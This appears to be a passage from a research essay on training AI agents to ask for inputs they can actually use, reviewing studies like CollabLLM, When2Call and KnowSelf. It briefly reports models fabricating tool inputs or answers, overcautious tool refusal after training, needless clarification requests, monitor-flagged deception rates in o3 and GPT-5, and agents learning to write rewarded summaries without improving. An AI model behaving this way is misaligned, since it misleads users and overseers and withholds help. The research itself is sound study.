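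The researchers started with three models that had already learned from examples to ask clarifying questions. Further training with a standard single-turn reward model changed the accuracy of the final answers by between −0.6 and +2.4 points on a 100-point scale. Training on the later answers raised accuracy by 5.0 to 6.9 points.

In another test, the model could either ask or answer directly. A separate classifier was better than the model at recognising ambiguous questions (59.0% against 53.7%), but its decisions led to slightly worse answers (23.9 against 24.3 points). Zhang and colleagues conclude that their model had learned not to ask when it couldn't make good use of the reply. An agent needs this skill to avoid unusable requests, but a difference of 0.4 points is weak evidence that the model learned it.

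*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) later extended the idea to longer conversations. It simulated continuations a few turns long from each candidate reply, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. It scored each continuation for success at the task and for how engaging it was, minus a penalty for the amount of text. A reply's reward was the average score of its continuations.

In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. One candidate reply writes the code immediately, making several assumptions the user didn't ask for, and another asks about them first. A judge that saw only the replies rated the code higher, but the longer-term reward was much higher for the questions, which led to a correct function.

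The trained model solved 13.0% of coding problems, compared with 11.0% for the original model when prompted to ask clarifying questions. In a study with 201 people, it reduced the time they spent writing a document by 10.4% compared with the original model. But it asked more needless questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on about 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on about 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

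This method could reinforce requests for inputs the agent can't use, because the simulated user is a language model that replies in text. If the agent asked for a screen recording, the simulated user would probably just describe the flicker, and training would reward the request because the description was usable. The penalty would also be a poor measure of the user's effort, because it counts words and a real recording takes effort but almost no typing.

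*Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) compares questions more directly. It takes a recorded run, goes back to one step, tries eight alternative questions there and continues each to the end. Whether the run answered the task decided only 6% of the comparisons used for training. The rest depended on how soon the agent found all the evidence it needed and how much each turn contributed. Success alone may likewise be a poor measure of requests for files, because an agent can often fix a bug despite a wasted upload, so the reward would have to include the user's effort.

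*Interactive Person Retrieval with On-the-Fly Visual Feedback* (2026) trains a model to find a person in a collection of images by questioning a witness. A valid question earns a reward only if the answer improves the search. An invalid question earns a penalty and never reaches the witness. Of the rewards in these experiments, this one is the closest to what is needed to discourage requests for unusable inputs. Developers could treat a request for a video recording as invalid wherever the deployment can't process video.

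### Calling a tool, asking or declining

Other experiments train models to recognise what their tools allow. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) started with questions that a model could answer by calling a tool it had, then altered them in two ways. One version left out a detail the tool required, so the model should ask for it. The other replaced the question with a related one that the tool couldn't answer, so the model should say it couldn't help.

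The experiments used two small models, trained either to imitate the correct responses or on pairs of correct and incorrect ones. The results below are for the larger model, which had 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Score on When2Call (0 to 100) | Chose a tool call when it had no tools | Correct tool calls on another benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool examples | 31.9 | 19% | 62.2% |
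| With When2Call examples to imitate | 49.4 | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| With When2Call pairs | 52.4 | 1.2% | 62.5% |

Training by imitation made the model too cautious about using tools. Training on the pairs avoided this in the larger model, but the smaller model's rate of correct calls still fell from 57.9% to 54.0%.

*When2Call* is more relevant to unusable requests than its design suggests. Ross and colleagues found that models from the Qwen and xLAM families rarely responded that they couldn't answer, and instead made up an answer or asked the user for more information. Suppose a student asks for their grades, and the agent's only tool looks up addresses. If the agent asks for a student number, the request is unusable even though the input is only text. The student can supply the number and the agent can read it, but the agent has no tool that can use it to find the grades.

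In 3,000 of Ross and colleagues' training pairs, the correct response was to decline. They chose the incorrect response at random from three types, one of which was a question to the user. About 1,000 pairs should therefore have trained the model to decline instead of asking for something no tool could use. The published scores don't isolate the effect of these pairs, and none of the pairs trains a model to ask for something else that it can use.

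An earlier experiment suggests that rewarding finished tasks may not be enough. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, studied models that called irrelevant tools or made up the information a tool needed. For Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 50.8% of tool calls had these faults. Training that rewarded success on the whole task lowered this only to 50.5%.

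The researchers then altered 6,000 of 10,000 training tasks by swapping in the wrong tools or hiding necessary details. They trained the model to change tools or talk to the user in these cases, which reduced the fault rate to 23.4%. Finally, they sampled the model's own actions and trained it to rank a correct call first, a question or change of tool second, and a faulty call last. This lowered the fault rate to 14.6%, and the share of tasks completed without such errors rose from 65.3% to 77.2%.

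Xu and colleagues also found that adding more ordinary examples improved task success but didn't reduce the faults. They suggest that the ordinary data contained too few tasks the model couldn't complete. A reward for finished tasks may therefore reduce unusable requests only if the training includes deployments where the natural request fails. Their own ranking wouldn't reduce unusable requests, because it treats all questions to the user alike.

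In *Agentic Knowledgeable Self-awareness*, Qiao, Qiu and colleagues (2025) used a model's own attempts to teach it when it needs help. Their method, KnowSelf, has an agent try each step of a simulated household or shopping task. If its first action is wrong, it reconsiders, and if it is still wrong, the researchers mark the step as needing outside knowledge and add a relevant tip. They then train the agent to produce these markers itself, first by imitation and then by comparing correct outputs with its own mistakes.

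On the household tasks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 84.3% and used outside knowledge for 15% of its actions. Two similar methods that supplied knowledge at every step scored 75.4% and 77.6%. Too much help can evidently lower an agent's score, and an agent can learn to use help selectively.

KnowSelf's labels are its most useful part for this problem because they record what the agent could do, rather than what a rater thought it could do. Developers could label requests in the same way, by sending each requested file through the deployment and recording whether the agent can use it. KnowSelf doesn't test this, since the tips always arrived as readable text and no users were involved.

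### Training data that would target the error

A model needs to be trained on the same task in several deployments to learn which requests its deployment supports. For a given task, the correct request should vary only with the description of the deployment.

| What the description states | What the agent should do about the flicker |
|---|---|
| Text only | Ask for a written description |
| Text and images, with a shell that can cut video into stills | Ask for a recording |
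| Video, at one frame per second | Ask for a written description, since the frames would probably miss the flicker |
| Text and images, with a browser the agent can control | Reproduce the flicker itself and ask for nothing |

The model's input has to state what the deployment can use. Suppose 70% of the training deployments can use video and 30% can't, but the model can't tell them apart. With the earlier numbers, always asking for a recording earns 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.58 on average, while always asking for a description earns 0.55. Training would therefore favour asking for a recording everywhere, even with a perfect reward. A model that is told whether the deployment can use video, and chooses accordingly, earns 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.55 = 0.655.

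As in the test proposed earlier, the simulated user has to send real files, which researchers could record in advance. The reward should subtract the effort a real person would have spent sending them, even though the simulated user spends none.

The agent should also practise handling failed uploads. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which studies querying tools rather than people, describes training that gives separate credit for making a call and for handling the result. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model still answered 78% of 200 questions correctly when a tool returned garbled text. It could answer these questions without the tool, so the result shows that it could ignore useless output but doesn't show whether it would admit to needing something else.

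Agents learn little from mistakes they rarely make in training. Many training methods sample a group of replies to the same situation and reward each one relative to the others. If an agent makes an unusable request in 1% of replies, only about 8% of groups of eight will contain one. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a similar problem with a bonus for questions that repaired gaps in a conversation. The bonus changed the comparison in only 2% to 7% of groups and didn't improve success on new tasks. Researchers should therefore choose situations where the agent is likely to make an unusable request, such as visual bugs in products that accept only text.

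Researchers have tried most of these components separately. Ross and colleagues and Xu and colleagues varied the available tools, and Wu and colleagues rewarded later outcomes. *RealControlBench* (2026) withholds a tool or a necessary detail and supplies it later in the conversation, at which point the agent should change its decision. However, it tests methods that adjust a model's internal activity while it runs and does not train models on varied deployments. Researchers could base new training tasks on the 26,616 tool operations that Li and colleagues identified as depending on something language models lack, including the ability to process certain kinds of media.

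None of these studies combines varied descriptions of accepted inputs with users who send actual files. AI companies may have run such a study without publishing it.

### Products that change after training

A model that learns "I can't watch video" will be wrong as soon as its product adds video support. Copilot's image support for Claude changed within a month, much faster than most companies retrain their models.

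Varied deployments answer much of this objection. No fixed belief about video would be right in all of them, so the model has to learn to read the description. An older system, Gorilla, used this approach for software tools. According to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of agent research, Gorilla's developers included retrieved documentation in the training examples so that the model could adapt when the documentation changed.

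Developers would still have to keep the descriptions up to date, and a model trained this way may follow an outdated description more consistently than an ordinary model would. But developers could correct the description without retraining the model.

### The risk of fewer useful questions

A penalty for bad requests could teach an agent to stop asking. In one large set of logs, coding agents asked questions in only about 3% of turns, so a fall to 2% would remove a third of their questions.

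*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern. It reports that trained models asked better questions but stopped too early when they could decide when to stop. On average, they got between 0.45 and 4.78 fewer answers than a baseline that asked as many questions as there were missing details. Training with impatient simulated users gave no clear advantage with impatient users later.

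An extra penalty can also discourage requests that are worth making. In the dropdown example, asking for a recording is better than acting at once if the chance *q* that the agent can use it is above 0.25. Suppose developers deduct another 0.2 whenever the recording turns out to be unusable. The net value becomes

0.4q − 0.1 − 0.2(1 − q) = 0.6q − 0.3

and the break-even point rises to 0.5. The agent would then stop making requests with chances between 0.25 and 0.5, although users would benefit from them on average. A reward that already includes the user's effort doesn't need this penalty, except perhaps early in training, when the model needs a clearer signal.

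Developers can also compare two questions instead of comparing a question with a reply that asks nothing. If they reward a request for a description over a request for a recording, they don't directly reward the model for asking fewer questions. They would still need to include needless questions among the rejected replies. CollabLLM produced more needless questions after training, and OpenAI lists requests for unnecessary confirmation among the deceptive behaviours it found in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

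Rewarding more questions isn't a solution either. In *Not Every User Says It All*, the trained agent already asked in 76% of the cases where an identifier was missing. It mainly struggled to work out which task requirement was still unmet. Similarly, an agent trying to fix a flickering menu may need a better idea of what would help rather than more encouragement to ask.

### Learning the words without the behaviour

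A model might learn to say "I can't view video" and still ask for a recording. Tang and colleagues found a related gap between what a model is told and what it does. In the deployment that had a scheduler, giving the model facts about it didn't reduce broken promises.

*Not Every User Says It All* trained agents with a reward for accurately summarizing where a task stood, but the summaries' accuracy was almost unrelated to success, with correlations between −0.07 and +0.04. When agents wrote the summary once, after the conversation, they learned to write it without getting better at the task. Rewarding accurate statements about video could fail in the same way, so the reward should depend on what the agent asks for.

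Phrasing can also distort test results. The 8-billion-parameter model from *When2Call* scored 52.4 when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to fixed answers, but 66.1 when it replied freely and another model classified its replies. Ross and colleagues suggest that training had biased it toward the phrasings in its training data. The fixed wording hid some of the improvement here, but a test that checks for a familiar disclaimer could exaggerate it.

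Some learned behaviour carries over to new situations. Xu and colleagues tested their Llama model on three unfamiliar collections of tools, where its rate of faulty calls fell from 8–12% to 3–8%. KnowSelf also did better than comparable trained agents on types of household task missing from its training. In a large sample representative of real ChatGPT use, OpenAI's monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. OpenAI attributes the drop to its measures against deception, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the figures cover much more than missing inputs.

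Researchers could test for this in requests by training an agent on limits on images and video, then checking whether it also respects limits on audio files, private links and credentials. They should also include a new deployment where the agent can use video, to catch an agent that has only learned to avoid asking for recordings.
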